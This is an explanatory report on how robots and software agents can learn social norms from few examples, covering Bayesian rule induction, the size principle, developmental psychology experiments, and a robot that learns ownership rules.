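# Learning social norms from few examples: how autonomous agents acquire rules of conduct from single instances and specific cases

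## What has to be learned, and why one example is not enough by itself

Norm learning is the part of artificial intelligence and robotics that studies how a machine can learn the rules of conduct of the people or other machines around it. Programmers can write some of these rules in advance, but not all of them, because the rules differ from one household or office to the next and change over time, and nobody has put most of them into words. A robot or software agent has to learn the rest on the spot, from evidence such as an instruction, a reprimand, or a few days of watching.

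*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a house-cleaning robot that reaches for a mug nobody seems to be using, to take it to the sink. Someone calls out: "Don't, that's Casey's!" The paper identifies at least three pieces of information in this remark, though people take it in as one: the mug belongs to Casey, the robot must not pick it up, and the reason is that it is Casey's, which points to a general rule about belongings. Speakers can also give these parts separately. "This is my desk" is only a claim of ownership, "Don't throw this wallet away" is only a prohibition about one object, and "Don't touch dirty things" is only a general rule.

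The verdict is enough to save Casey's mug, but it does not settle what the robot should do about the next mug. This is a small example of the problem of norm learning.

### What a social norm is

A social norm is a rule shared in a group about what behaviour is permitted, forbidden or required, and people tend to disapprove when someone breaks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms very similarly, and adds that a newcomer has to notice that a rule governs a behaviour before inferring which rule it is.

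The words "tend to disapprove" are a compromise. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test environment in which an agent joins a simulated community, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by publicly visible sanctions (responses to a violation, such as a reprimand or a penalty). Including sanctions in the definition is convenient in a simulation, where the designers decide who gets punished, but it is too narrow for human groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites evidence of norms that carry no sanctions, and notes that people often comply when they have almost no chance of being caught.

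Regular behaviour is not enough to make a norm either. The same article gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which most people do whether or not they expect others to do it. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people follow a social norm because they believe that enough others conform to it and that enough others expect them to conform. A learner can count how many people conform, but it has to infer what they expect of each other.

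Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, list further features of norms that matter to a learner. A norm applies beyond the present occasion, to anyone in equivalent circumstances; otherwise, a verdict on one mug would not help the learner judge the next. People can also violate a norm, whereas a locked door physically stops them. But norms usually depend on context. Hitting someone is acceptable in a boxing match but not in daily life, so a learner who applies a verdict from one setting to another may overgeneralize.

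### What people do and what they may do

In psychology, a descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, warn that the two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what others approve of. Only injunctive norms count as social norms in this report.

One of their experiments shows how far people's behaviour can differ from what they approve of. Visitors to a hospital returned to a parking garage to find a large handbill under their windscreen wiper, with no bin in sight. When the experimenters had covered the floor with litter beforehand, 41% of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when the floor was clean. Among visitors who had just watched someone else drop a handbill, 54% littered in the dirty garage and 6% in the clean one. The researchers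 describe disapproval of littering as strong and widespread in the society. An agent that learned norms only by counting dropped handbills in the dirty garage would conclude that littering is normal there.

Someone could check the claim "People never eat on the bus" by riding buses, but "You should not eat on the bus" is a demand, which riding buses cannot confirm or refute. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) therefore describes a system that stores how common a behaviour is separately from whether it is acceptable. The paper's example is cheating, which happens often but which few people would call permissible.

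To describe what a norm demands, they use three basic statuses from deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission: obligatory, optional and impermissible. "Permissible" covers both obligatory and optional behaviour, since anything one must do is also something one may do. Tan and colleagues' robot learns only prohibitions and treats every action that no rule forbids as allowed.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) use both prohibitions and obligations in a simulated orchard. One prohibition keeps agents off any square that has apples and lies in foreign territory. An obligation has a trigger, a result and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must have cleaned it within the next 20 steps. Oldenburg and Tan point out that the distinction is not fundamental,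 because negating the effect turns either kind of rule into the other. But it matters to an observer, who can see the action that breaks a prohibition but can detect a broken obligation only when the deadline passes without the required result.

### The evidence an agent can receive

The most informative input is a *stated rule*, a general norm put into words, such as "don't touch my things". Even a stated rule can leave unclear when it applies and to what. Tan and colleagues observe that a person who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only "while I'm using it", and will almost never mean "don't touch anybody's stuff". The speaker may also have left out an exception, since many norms are defeasible, meaning that they admit exceptions. For example, someone may tell a robot that it can handle Blake's things but forget to exclude one favourite pencil.

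A *judged case* is one specific action in one specific situation, labelled as allowed or forbidden. "Don't throw this wallet away" is an example. It clearly forbids the action but doesn't specify whether the reason is that the wallet belongs to somebody, that it has money in it, or that it was lying on the desk.

A bare *sanction* can be even vaguer. Wynn, Satija and colleagues note in *Reading the Room* (2026) that people mostly punish by silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which identifies the rule that was broken. In their experiments with language-model agents, the community answers a newcomer who breaks its hidden norm with the words "No response." The newcomer has to work out which part of what it just wrote broke the norm. It must also recognise that it is being sanctioned, and a refusal to cooperate could be a punishment or another violation. But according to *A Theory of Appropriateness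 That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), one of the main functions of a sanction is to inform agents other than its target, since everyone who sees the reprimand, or hears gossip about it, learns something about what the group accepts.

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and actions by someone assumed to follow the norms. A situation (many papers write "state") is how things stand at one moment, such as where the mugs are and who is in the room. An action is what the agent does next, and its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the agent tries to make the total over time as large as possible. A cleaning robot, for example, might get one point for every dirty cup that reaches the sink. A constraint is a limit on which actions or situations are acceptable, separate from that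 goal. Suppose a person clears the table but leaves Casey's mug. The recording would show the same movements whether a constraint protects the mug or the mug was still half full and clearing it would have earned no reward.

*Unlabelled behaviour* is what people do when nobody has vouched for them, so the learner cannot even assume that they are complying. According to Li and colleagues, compliant behaviour can narrow the range of candidate norms, while a sanction is direct evidence that the community considers a particular action impermissible. Behaviour that draws no reaction is harder to interpret. Olson and Forbus imagine a child on a first visit to a Texas Roadhouse restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. The visitor looks round for disapproval, but nobody responds. Throwing shells is apparently not forbidden, but the visitor cannot tell whether it is optional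 or expected.

A learner can also mistake people's habits for norms. Wynn and colleagues gave the members of one community a norm that every message must contain a certain symbol, along with some quirks that nobody enforced. One agent wrote that the norm required the symbol and also a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

### Four rules that fit one mug

The mug example shows how much a judged case leaves undecided. Tan and colleagues write `forbid X if Y` to mean that action X is forbidden on any object that meets condition Y. Their example, `forbid trash if ownedBy any`, forbids throwing away anything that has an owner. The robot could draw any of the four rules below from the kitchen scene. They are written in the same style and ordered from narrowest to broadest, with what each implies for a second mug.

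| Rule | Another mug of Casey's | Blake's mug | A mug nobody owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `forbid pickUp if isThisMug` | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| `forbid pickUp if ownedBy Casey` | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| `forbid pickUp if ownedBy any` | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| `forbid pickUp` (no condition) | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

All four rules forbid picking up the mug that the robot reached for, so we cannot tell from the verdict which one is right. If the mug is blue and stands on the windowsill, a rule about blue things and a rule about windowsills also fit.

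The speaker's reason, "that's Casey's", probably rules out the top and bottom rows for a listener who assumes that people mention facts because they matter. But the listener must already hold that assumption, and the two middle rows, which differ on Blake's mug, still remain.

More cases would not solve the problem on their own either. Suppose the kitchen holds ten objects, and the robot considers every possible way of sorting them into "may pick up" and "may not". There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. The verdict that it may not pick up Casey's mug rules out half of them, leaving 512. The robot may pick up the second mug in 256 of these and may not in the other 256, and the same even split holds for each of the other eight objects. After nine verdicts, two sortings remain, and they differ only on the tenth object. A learner that treats all sortings alike therefore learns nothing from these verdicts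 about objects that nobody has judged.

The learner needs something other than the data to choose among the rules that fit it. Machine-learning researchers call this a *bias*, with no suggestion of prejudice, and *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) argues that learners need one to generalize. In norm learning, the bias has two parts. The first is the *hypothesis space*, the set of all rules the learner can consider, which the table has cut from 1,024 sortings to four rules. The second is a preference among the rules that survive the evidence. In principle, the space could be so small that only one rule survives and no preference is needed, but then the designer has more or less written the norm in advance. Methods that never write a rule down also need a preference. A system that compares a new case with old ones gets its preference from its measure of which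 cases are alike.

A common approach is to prefer the simplest rule that fits. The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* points out that which hypothesis is simplest depends on the language the learner uses to state them. A robot whose vocabulary includes `ownedBy` can express "Casey's things" as a single condition. A robot with words only for colours and places would need a long list to pick out the same objects, and "blue things" would be much simpler for it to state.

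Bayes' rule turns such a preference into arithmetic. Before it sees any example, the learner gives each candidate rule a probability, its *prior*. After some evidence the new probability is

P(rule | evidence) = P(evidence | rule) × P(rule) / P(evidence).

The formula multiplies each rule's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that rule, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the four rows of the table have invented priors of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and speakers always judge correctly. The verdict "forbidden" on Casey's mug was certain under every rule, so the probabilities don't change. The robot's predictions therefore come entirely from the prior. It should expect another mug of Casey's to be off limits with probability 0.9 (the summed probability of the three rules that forbid it), Blake's with probability 0.5 and an unowned mug with probability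 0.1.

If someone then says that the robot may pick up Blake's mug, this second judged case eliminates the two broadest rules. The probability of the rule about Casey's things rises to 0.8, and that of the rule about this one mug rises to 0.2. What the robot learns also depends on its prior. If the prior put nearly all its weight on the unconditional `forbid pickUp`, the robot would stop clearing mugs altogether after one reprimand. This is *overgeneralisation*, learning a rule that covers more than the real norm does. A robot whose prior strongly favoured the narrowest rule would need a new reprimand for every mug in the house.

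Olson and Forbus say that it is not clear how one would obtain priors for norms, and they use Dempster–Shafer theory instead, which lets a learner leave part of its belief uncommitted. This removes the need for a prior, but the learner still needs a list of possible answers from the start, which in their case is the three statuses. Their system also takes the behaviour, and the setting if there is one, from a sentence that states the norm, so it does not have to generalise from one mug to other mugs. People generalise in this way all the time, often from a single observed action, so they evidently start with expectations of some kind.

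### Two meanings of "one-shot learning"

One-shot learning of a norm means acquiring it from a single input, but researchers use the term for very different kinds of input. Tan and colleagues use it for direct instruction, in which someone states a rule and the robot adopts it after checking it against the cases it already knows. Their robot can also form a general rule from several specific cases, which they call *inductive learning* and contrast with one-shot learning. Elsewhere the single input is a specific instance, as in the title of *One-Shot Learning from a Demonstration with Hierarchical Latent Language* (2022).

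The tasks differ in who does the generalising. A speaker who states a rule has already done most of it, and the learner still has to understand the sentence and guess its unspoken limits. A learner given one judged case has to generalise from this mug to other mugs by itself, and its success depends on how well its hypothesis space and prior happen to suit the household. A system can be very good at learning stated rules yet unable to generalise from a bare "Don't", so a report that it learns norms in one shot means little unless we know which input it received.

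## Why a few examples can suffice: prior expectations and the evidence from people

The verdict on Casey's mug left the probabilities of the four rules unchanged, assuming that the robot picked the mug and a person then judged it. If the person instead picked the mug as an example of what the robot must leave alone, the choice is also evidence, because someone with a narrow rule in mind has fewer examples to choose from than someone with a broad rule.

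### The size principle

A guest arrives at a house with ten rooms, two of which have carpets. The guest thinks the household forbids shoes either in only the two carpeted rooms (the narrow rule) or in all ten (the broad rule). The host gives examples, each time picking at random one of the rooms where shoes are actually forbidden, possibly the same room twice. The chance that an example is a particular carpeted room is 1/2 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the broad rule. So one carpeted example is five times as probable under the narrow rule, and each further one multiplies that ratio by five.

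| Carpeted examples so far | Probability under the narrow rule | Probability under the broad rule | Ratio | Narrow rule's probability, if it started at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 5 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/100 | 25 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/1,000 | 125 | 0.93 |

The guest in the last column first considers the broad rule nine times as probable as the narrow one. After three examples, the guest considers the narrow rule more probable, even though the host never mentioned a room where shoes are allowed.

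Psychologists call this the size principle. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, write it as

P(examples | rule) = (1 / size of the rule)ⁿ,

where n is the number of examples and the size of a rule is how many cases it covers. The formula applies to rules that fit all the examples; any other rule gets zero. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, explains the idea with dice. A friend owns dice with six to ten sides, picks one, rolls it twelve times and never gets more than a five. Any of the dice could have done that. But a given sequence of such rolls is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as probable with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

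### Who picks the examples

The calculation assumes that the host chooses examples from the rooms that the rule covers, which psychologists call *strong sampling*. Suppose instead that the guest wanders around in shoes, and the host says "not in here" whenever the rule applies. This is *weak sampling*, in which the rule determines the label but not which room the guest is in. In a carpeted room both rules make the label "forbidden" certain, so the ratio is 1 after one reprimand and still 1 after three. The guest would learn far more from walking into the kitchen and hearing that shoes are fine there, because that would eliminate the broad rule.

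Much real evidence probably lies in between. If the guest thinks each example is equally likely to be the host's deliberate choice or an accident of where the guest was standing (in any of the ten rooms), the example's probability is 0.3 under the narrow rule and 0.1 under the broad one. The ratios after one, two and three examples are then 3, 9 and 27.

A guest who keeps coming in through a carpeted hall may hear three reprimands there and easily mistake them for chosen examples. The guest would then believe the evidence favours the narrow rule by 125 to 1, when it favours neither rule, and would walk into the kitchen in muddy boots.

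The same arithmetic changes what the robot should conclude from Casey's mug. Suppose the house holds 25 objects, 20 of them have owners, and Casey owns five. The four rules ("this mug only", "Casey's things", "anything with an owner" and "everything") keep their invented priors of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. If a person chooses the mug as an example, "this mug only" rises to 0.49 and "Casey's things" stays close to 0.4. If the second example is Casey's plate, "this mug only" is ruled out and "Casey's things" rises to 0.93. Under weak sampling, after the same two verdicts, "Casey's things" and "anything with an owner" would each have a probability of 0.44.

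The jump after the first example points to a weakness in the size principle, which needs a prior that favours rules of a sensible breadth. The smallest rule that fits any set of examples covers only those examples, so a learner that gave every conceivable rule the same prior would end up with "a hypothesis that calls for no generalization at all", a phrase Partington and colleagues quote from an earlier paper on word learning.

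### Learning rules about acts

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, use the size principle to explain an old puzzle in moral psychology. People commonly think a rule such as "keep your promises" governs their own conduct but doesn't require them to minimise promise-breaking overall, even when they could stop somebody else from breaking a promise. One explanation is that emotions drive the distinction. Another, modelled on Noam Chomsky's theory of language, is that people are born with a moral grammar, the argument being that children draw finer distinctions than anyone teaches them.

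Nichols and colleagues point out that every case covered by a rule against causing a bad outcome is also covered by a rule against causing or allowing it. A child who hears only about people causing such outcomes should therefore come to favour the narrower, act-based rule.

The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which participants saw examples of a rule violation where someone's action caused a certain outcome. Participants extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to a person who failed to prevent the outcome, unless the examples had included such failures. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that a single example of an intentional violation was enough for participants to infer an act-based rule.

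The size principle does not easily explain that last result. If the broader rule covers twice as many cases as the narrower one, a single example favors the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. Participants who reached a firm conclusion from one example probably already expected an act-based rule, so the experiment is evidence about their prior expectations as well as about how they weigh examples.

The blog post raises a different objection. Its author finds the participants' behaviour sensible for arbitrary rules, but argues that people can also ask what a rule is for, then extend it to cases that serve the same purpose or repair it where it fails to. For example, someone who exploits a loophole follows the wording of a law but defeats its purpose. Counting cases will not reveal the loophole, because the size principle uses only which cases a rule covers. May adds that many everyday wrongs are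 omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and unwashed dishes. This is compatible with the theory, since examples of omissions should lead a learner to the wider rule. But May wants a theory of moral learning to explain the wide rules as fully as the narrow ones.

### To whom a norm applies

A norm can also apply to some groups and not others. For example, only cashiers may take money from the till. Partington and colleagues call such norms *parochial* and norms that apply to everyone *inclusive*. They tested whether people infer which kind a norm is from the statistics of the examples.

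The researchers showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. They then played a video that labelled each of four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, "This is against the rule." That group made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the island's population, or 100% in a version with no second group. Participants judged other ribbon-wearers, including a member of the group left out of the video and a purple, spiky visitor. They then repeated the task with hats.

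If the rule binds everybody, the probability of four violators in a row coming from a 20% minority is only 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625, whereas four in a row from an 80% majority would be unremarkable. The table shows the share of judgments that apply the rule to someone outside the group in the video, and compares the answers with those of a Bayesian learner that starts with no preference between a parochial and an inclusive rule.

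| Share of the island in the violators' group | Unbiased Bayesian learner | Adults | Children aged 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

The adults moved in the direction the size principle predicts, but they were far more inclusive than the unbiased learner. Partington and colleagues conclude that people reason in a Bayesian way from a prior that favours inclusive rules.

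But an inclusive prior can explain only part of the gap. On the island with a single group, group size provides no evidence, so the adults' 70% there is a rough measure of their prior. Starting from that prior, four examples from a 20% minority should have lowered the figure to below 1%, but it fell only to 28%. That drop corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 6 to 1, roughly what a single example from such a minority should supply. Perhaps the participants did not treat four violators in one short video as four independent draws. The average may also combine different kinds of people. In the 20% condition, adults confined the rule to the violators' group in 54% of the trials that the researchers could interpret and applied it to everyone, including the visitor, in 24%.

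The researchers then ran the 20% and 80% conditions over video calls with 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds behaved much like the adults. They confined the rule to the violators' group in 33% of trials when that group was a small minority, and in 18% when it was the majority. Five- and six-year-olds' judgments did not vary with group size, and they applied the rule to everyone about 60% of the time in both conditions. But when asked to put the rule into words, even the younger children who gave a usable answer tended to take the group sizes into account. The children's data are noisier than the adults'. The researchers dropped 22% of the children's trials (against 12% for adults) because the child had not applied the rule even to another member of the violators' own group.

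### A norm from one action that nobody judged

In all of these experiments, someone told the participants that a rule existed. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, had already removed some of these hints by showing children new actions without phrases like "this is the way it goes". Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, removed nearly all the rest by showing children a single action without stating a rule or saying whether the action was right or wrong.

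Each of their two experiments involved 48 three-year-olds in a German city. An adult rummaged in a bag, laughed at what she found, and did something pointless with it, such as pulling an object towards herself with a hooked branch. For a third of the children, she made eye contact and showed them the action. Another third watched a stranger do it on purpose at a nearby table, and the rest saw the stranger make the same movement by accident, with an "Oops!" Then a puppet, which had been asleep, achieved much the same result with a different movement. Each child did four such tasks, and the researchers counted the tasks in which the child protested.

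In the first experiment, the averages were 1.56 protests out of four when the adult demonstrated the action, 1.13 when the stranger did it on purpose and 0.38 when it was an accident. In the second, the adult took junk out of a rubbish bag, so that the children would have no reason to think the objects had a proper use. The averages fell to 0.94, 0.81 and 0.19. In both experiments, the children protested significantly more after intentional actions than after accidents, and whether the adult was teaching made no significant difference.

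The accident condition is the most persuasive part of the design, because children who merely enjoyed correcting a clumsy puppet would have corrected it in all three conditions. But the effect is modest. Even in the strongest condition, the children let the puppet's behaviour pass in most tasks. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some were too shy to speak up. Their definition of protest is also wide, including "You should not do it this way!" but also "Not like this!", showing the puppet the adult's movement, and telling an adult that the puppet did it differently. A child could do several of these things while believing only that the puppet had got the game wrong.

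If the children did infer a norm, they were mistaken, because there was none. Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists" for this reason. They think children react this way when an action is arbitrary and seems to be done for its own sake, and doubt that they do so for every intentional action. Even so, such a child learns quickly but also infers norms that don't exist, which is a form of overgeneralisation.

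In the 2026 paper *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, participants who saw one group member follow a possible norm, and nobody deviate from it, put the probability that the norm existed significantly above one half. When some members did deviate, participants' estimates rose with the share who conformed. This supports the claim that one action can count as evidence of a norm, though a probability above one half can still be far from certainty.

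The 2025 study *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* showed children a slideshow about an unfamiliar neighbourhood whose residents behaved either well or badly towards each other. The children inferred how people there behaved (a descriptive norm), extended this to kinds of behaviour they had not seen, and adjusted their own conduct while "in" the neighbourhood. Their own views about how people *should* behave (their injunctive norms) did not change.

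### Inborn bias or reasonable inference

The island experiment contributed to a dispute about why so many human norms apply only within a group. According to one influential view, people evolved to coordinate with their own group, so merely noticing that a group exists makes a learner treat the group's habits as binding on its members. The evidence for this view includes earlier studies that also used Hibbles and Glerks. When researchers told children aged 3 to 12 that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, most said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries.

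Partington and colleagues do not dispute those results, but they question the use of chance as the baseline for the children's answers. A learner that follows the size principle should also favour a parochial rule when all the evidence comes from one group, so parochial answers above chance do not reveal a bias. In their own experiment, the names and the share of ribbon-wearers were the same in every condition with two groups, and only the groups' relative sizes differed. The adults' answers changed with those sizes, which a bias triggered by the mere existence of groups would not explain. The youngest children gave inclusive answers, which also counts against the view that tribal thinking comes first.

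This shows that people do not need a tribal bias to learn parochial norms, but as Partington and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out that they have one. The rule in their study concerned ribbons and hats, the groups were imaginary, and the participants had no stake in either side.

A more general reply is that the statistical account moves the question into the prior. People extend norms to outsiders more than the examples justify, and they conclude from a single example that a rule is about acts. Something made them expect this in advance, and it could be inborn. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, an earlier conference paper, names the strength of the inclusive prior as a key factor, along with what people know about the relevant social categories. It also reports an experiment with 480 adults, which may well be the same one. A learner who has never divided the islanders into Hibbles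 and Glerks, for example, cannot consider a rule about Glerks.

Ayars and Nichols answer that people can learn the prior as well. Most rules people encounter are about acts, so people form what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an *overhypothesis*, a general expectation about what rules are like. Suppose a learner starts with no idea how common act-based rules are, then finds that nine out of ten rules are act-based. A standard estimate (add one to each count before taking the proportion) gives a probability of 10/12, or 0.83, that the eleventh rule is act-based, before the learner has seen any examples of it. In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols develops this idea and extends it to the assumption that whatever no rule forbids is allowed. Tan and colleagues built the same assumption into their robot rather than having the robot learn it.

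An overhypothesis only postpones the question, because the learner must be able to tell rules about acts from rules about consequences before it can count them. Partington and colleagues leave open whether the inclusive prior is an overhypothesis. It could also be an extra boost that people give to a broad, simple rule once they see that it fits. The age difference doesn't settle this. A preference that is strongest at age five seems less likely to come from slowly accumulated experience, but five-year-olds already have a good deal of experience.

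Children differ in how much experience they have with norms and what form it takes. Partington and colleagues cite an analysis of conversations in which parents seldom explained moral rules to young children and mostly said things like "no!" or "don't!" *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a 2026 paper on the Congo Basin, collects ethnographic examples of more deliberate teaching. Kalahari San parents encourage eight-month-olds who hand things to others, and Aka caregivers may insult, hit or withhold food from children who refuse to share. A child with that history who learns a new sharing norm from one example is drawing on years of earlier examples.

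In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) proposes an alternative to the views that norm learning is inborn or purely statistical. In her account, people genetically inherit only general-purpose processes that other species share. The ability to reason explicitly about norms is a "cognitive gadget" that each child develops through social interaction. If she is right, people partly learn from each other how to learn norms. Heyes presents this as a framework for testing the rival theories and does not claim to have settled the question.

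### What carries over to a machine

People in these experiments reached definite conclusions from one to four examples, which makes it reasonable to attempt norm learning from so few. But their conclusions aren't necessarily correct. The children with the puppet inferred a norm that didn't exist, and the island task had no right answer, because four ribbon-wearing Glerks are compatible with a rule about Glerks, a rule about ribbons, or a rule about Glerks in ribbons. Neither experiment measured how often a learner would break a real norm in a real group.

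A designer can use the size principle directly, since it needs only a list of candidate rules and a count of what each covers. Learning constraints from demonstrations involves similar arithmetic. But the designer also has to specify how the examples reach the robot. Someone who walks a robot through the kitchen and points at things it must not touch is choosing examples, whereas someone who shouts when the robot reaches for a mug is labelling a choice the robot made. A robot that treats the shout as a chosen example will draw its rules too narrowly and commit more violations. One that treats the examples from the tour as if they had arisen by chance will need many more of them than it should. A similar problem arises when the robot learns by watching other agents, because no teacher has selected what they do.

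The prior is harder to transfer to robots. People favoured inclusive rules in a game about ribbons, but that does not show what prior a hospital robot should have about who may open the medicine cabinet. A robot that extended every permission it observed to everyone would be dangerous there, while one that extended every prohibition might only be slow. The experiments measure what people believe and do not penalise either error, so the designer must decide separately how cautiously the robot should act on its beliefs.

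May suggests that machines could in turn be used to test Nichols's account of how people learn moral rules, which would be weakened if artificial learners could not acquire such rules under the conditions in which children do. A large language model would be a poor subject for this test because its training text contains more stated rules than any child hears. As with people, its success with a few examples would not show how much of the norm it had learned beforehand.

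## A robot that learns ownership norms from one instruction or several cases

The mug example comes from a paper by Tan and colleagues, who programmed Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, to accept both stated rules and judgments about specific cases. Programs have induced rules from examples for decades, but mostly from large, fixed collections of data. A household robot gets its examples one at a time and has to learn the norms while it is still unsure who owns what. Tan and colleagues call their system "an initial foray" into this problem.

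Uncertain ownership makes the problem harder because a reprimand can be evidence about either the rule or who owns the object. If someone stops the robot from throwing away a block, the robot may have the wrong rule about throwing things away, or it may have the right rule but not have known that the block belonged to somebody.

### Rules, permissions and owners

The robot stores its rules in the form used earlier, such as `forbid trash if ownedBy any`. It builds their conditions from a fixed vocabulary that includes an object's owner, its colour and the area it is in.

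The robot keeps judged cases separately from its rules, in a database of object-specific permissions. Each entry forbids or allows one action on one object, and the robot checks the database before it acts, so it can obey a verdict that fits none of its rules. The narrowest reading of "Don't, that's Casey's!" covers only that one mug, so it is a database entry rather than a rule. The entries also record exceptions, such as Blake's favourite pencil, and the robot learns its rules from them.

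The third store is a graph that links objects to people and stores the probability that each person owns each object. An object's probabilities can add up to more than 1 because people can own things together. If Alexis and Blake both claim an object, the robot records it as jointly owned.

When the robot is unsure who owns an object, it is also unsure whether its ownership rules apply. Suppose Alexis is the only person the robot knows, and the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis. The rule against throwing away owned things then applies to the wallet with 75% probability. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that probability is above a threshold that the user has set, and otherwise throws it away. The paper describes only one threshold, so the robot would apparently need no more certainty to throw a wallet away than to move it.

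### Four procedures for four kinds of input

The robot has separate procedures for learning from a forbidden case, an allowed case, a stated prohibition and a stated permission. All four use a beam search, which starts from a rule and adds conditions that each make it narrower, keeping only the most promising versions at each step. A rule *covers* a case if it forbids the action there.

When someone forbids an action on one object, the robot starts from a rule with no conditions, such as `forbid pickUp`. It then looks for a version that still covers the new object but covers as few allowed cases as possible. If the best version covers few enough allowed cases, the robot adds it to its rules and deletes any rule made redundant. Because ownership is uncertain, a case can count as a fraction. An allowed object that the rule forbids with probability 0.75 counts as three quarters of a case.

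When someone allows an action, the robot finds the existing rules that wrongly forbid it. For each rule, it searches for an exception, which is a narrower version of the rule that covers the newly allowed object and as few of the forbidden cases as possible. It then subtracts the exception from the rule. Suppose the robot may not pick up anything of Casey's, and someone then lets it take Casey's red cup. If all the forbidden things so far were blue, the robot could exempt Casey's red things and keep the rule for the rest. If every exception would also allow too many forbidden objects, the robot keeps the old rule and records the permission only in the database.

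When someone states a prohibition, the robot first checks whether its rules already cover it. If they don't, it adds conditions to the stated rule to exclude cases that people have allowed. It adopts the narrowed rule only if few enough allowed cases still fall under it.

The robot applies the reverse process to a stated permission, such as "you can throw away red things". It narrows the permission until it covers as few forbidden cases as possible, then subtracts it from every active rule. If the narrowed permission still covers too many forbidden cases, the robot ignores it.

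Tan and colleagues justify the narrowing with two maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Under the maxim of relevance, they should keep to what matters. Speakers therefore leave out conditions that are obvious from the context, such as "while I'm using it", but seldom add a detail like "my" for no reason. So the robot narrows a stated rule when needed to fit its cases, but never widens one.

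This is a sensible reading of how people talk, but the procedures follow it only roughly. The robot can add "while I'm using it" only if its vocabulary has a term for this condition. Otherwise it will look for another condition that happens to separate the allowed cases, perhaps a colour. The search also scores a narrowed prohibition only by the allowed cases it covers, so the score does not penalise unnecessary narrowing.

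The procedures also give old cases priority over a new statement. Suppose Casey has let the robot move several plates and then says, "From now on, don't touch my things." The robot would treat the earlier permissions as exceptions to the new rule, even though Casey meant to withdraw them.

### What one forbidden block teaches

In one of the paper's demonstrations, the robot learns a rule about picking up blocks from individual prohibitions and permissions alone. It already knows who, if anyone, owns each block. A person forbids it to pick up block 2, which belongs to Xuan (Tan, the paper's first author), then forbids two other owned blocks, and then allows it to pick up block 3, which nobody owns. The robot infers that it must not pick up anything that has an owner, so it refuses when someone asks for block 4, which is also Xuan's.

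The procedures can produce this result as follows, if the search prefers the broadest rule when several are equally good.

| Input | What the robot does | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Block 2 (owned) is forbidden | Starts from the rule with no conditions, finds no allowed cases to avoid | `forbid pickUp` |
| Two more owned blocks are forbidden | Finds nothing to correct | `forbid pickUp` |
| Block 3 (unowned) is allowed | Subtracts unowned objects, which frees none of the forbidden blocks | `forbid pickUp if ownedBy any` |

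The preference for the broadest rule is an assumption. After the first verdict, the robot has one forbidden case and no allowed ones, so no rule can wrongly cover an allowed case. Every rule that covers block 2 therefore has a perfect score, whether it applies to everything, owned things, Xuan's things or things of block 2's colour. The paper does not specify how the search breaks such ties, so one "don't" could stop the robot from picking up anything, or it could stop it from picking up only Xuan's blocks.

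The robot in the demonstration probably started with a rule broader than one about Xuan's things. Permission to pick up block 3 would not have conflicted with a rule about Xuan's things, so the robot would have had no reason to move to a rule about owners in general. The final test doesn't distinguish these two rules, because block 4 also belonged to Xuan and a robot with either rule would have refused. Asking for a block that belonged to a new person would have distinguished them.

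The scoring also ignores the size principle, because it counts errors but not how many objects a rule covers, so the robot learns nothing extra when a teacher has deliberately chosen the examples. The robot also commits to a single set of rules, whereas a Bayesian learner would keep several candidate sets, each with a probability, and could measure its remaining uncertainty.

### A wrong rule or an unknown owner

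The robot first estimates who owns what from people's claims. When someone says "that's mine", it uses the claim to train a classifier for that person, which predicts what else they own. The classifier compares objects by their position, their colour and how recently each person handled them, on the assumption that similar objects tend to have the same owner. Tan and colleagues compare this to how people in a new office assume that the things on a desk belong to whoever sits there.

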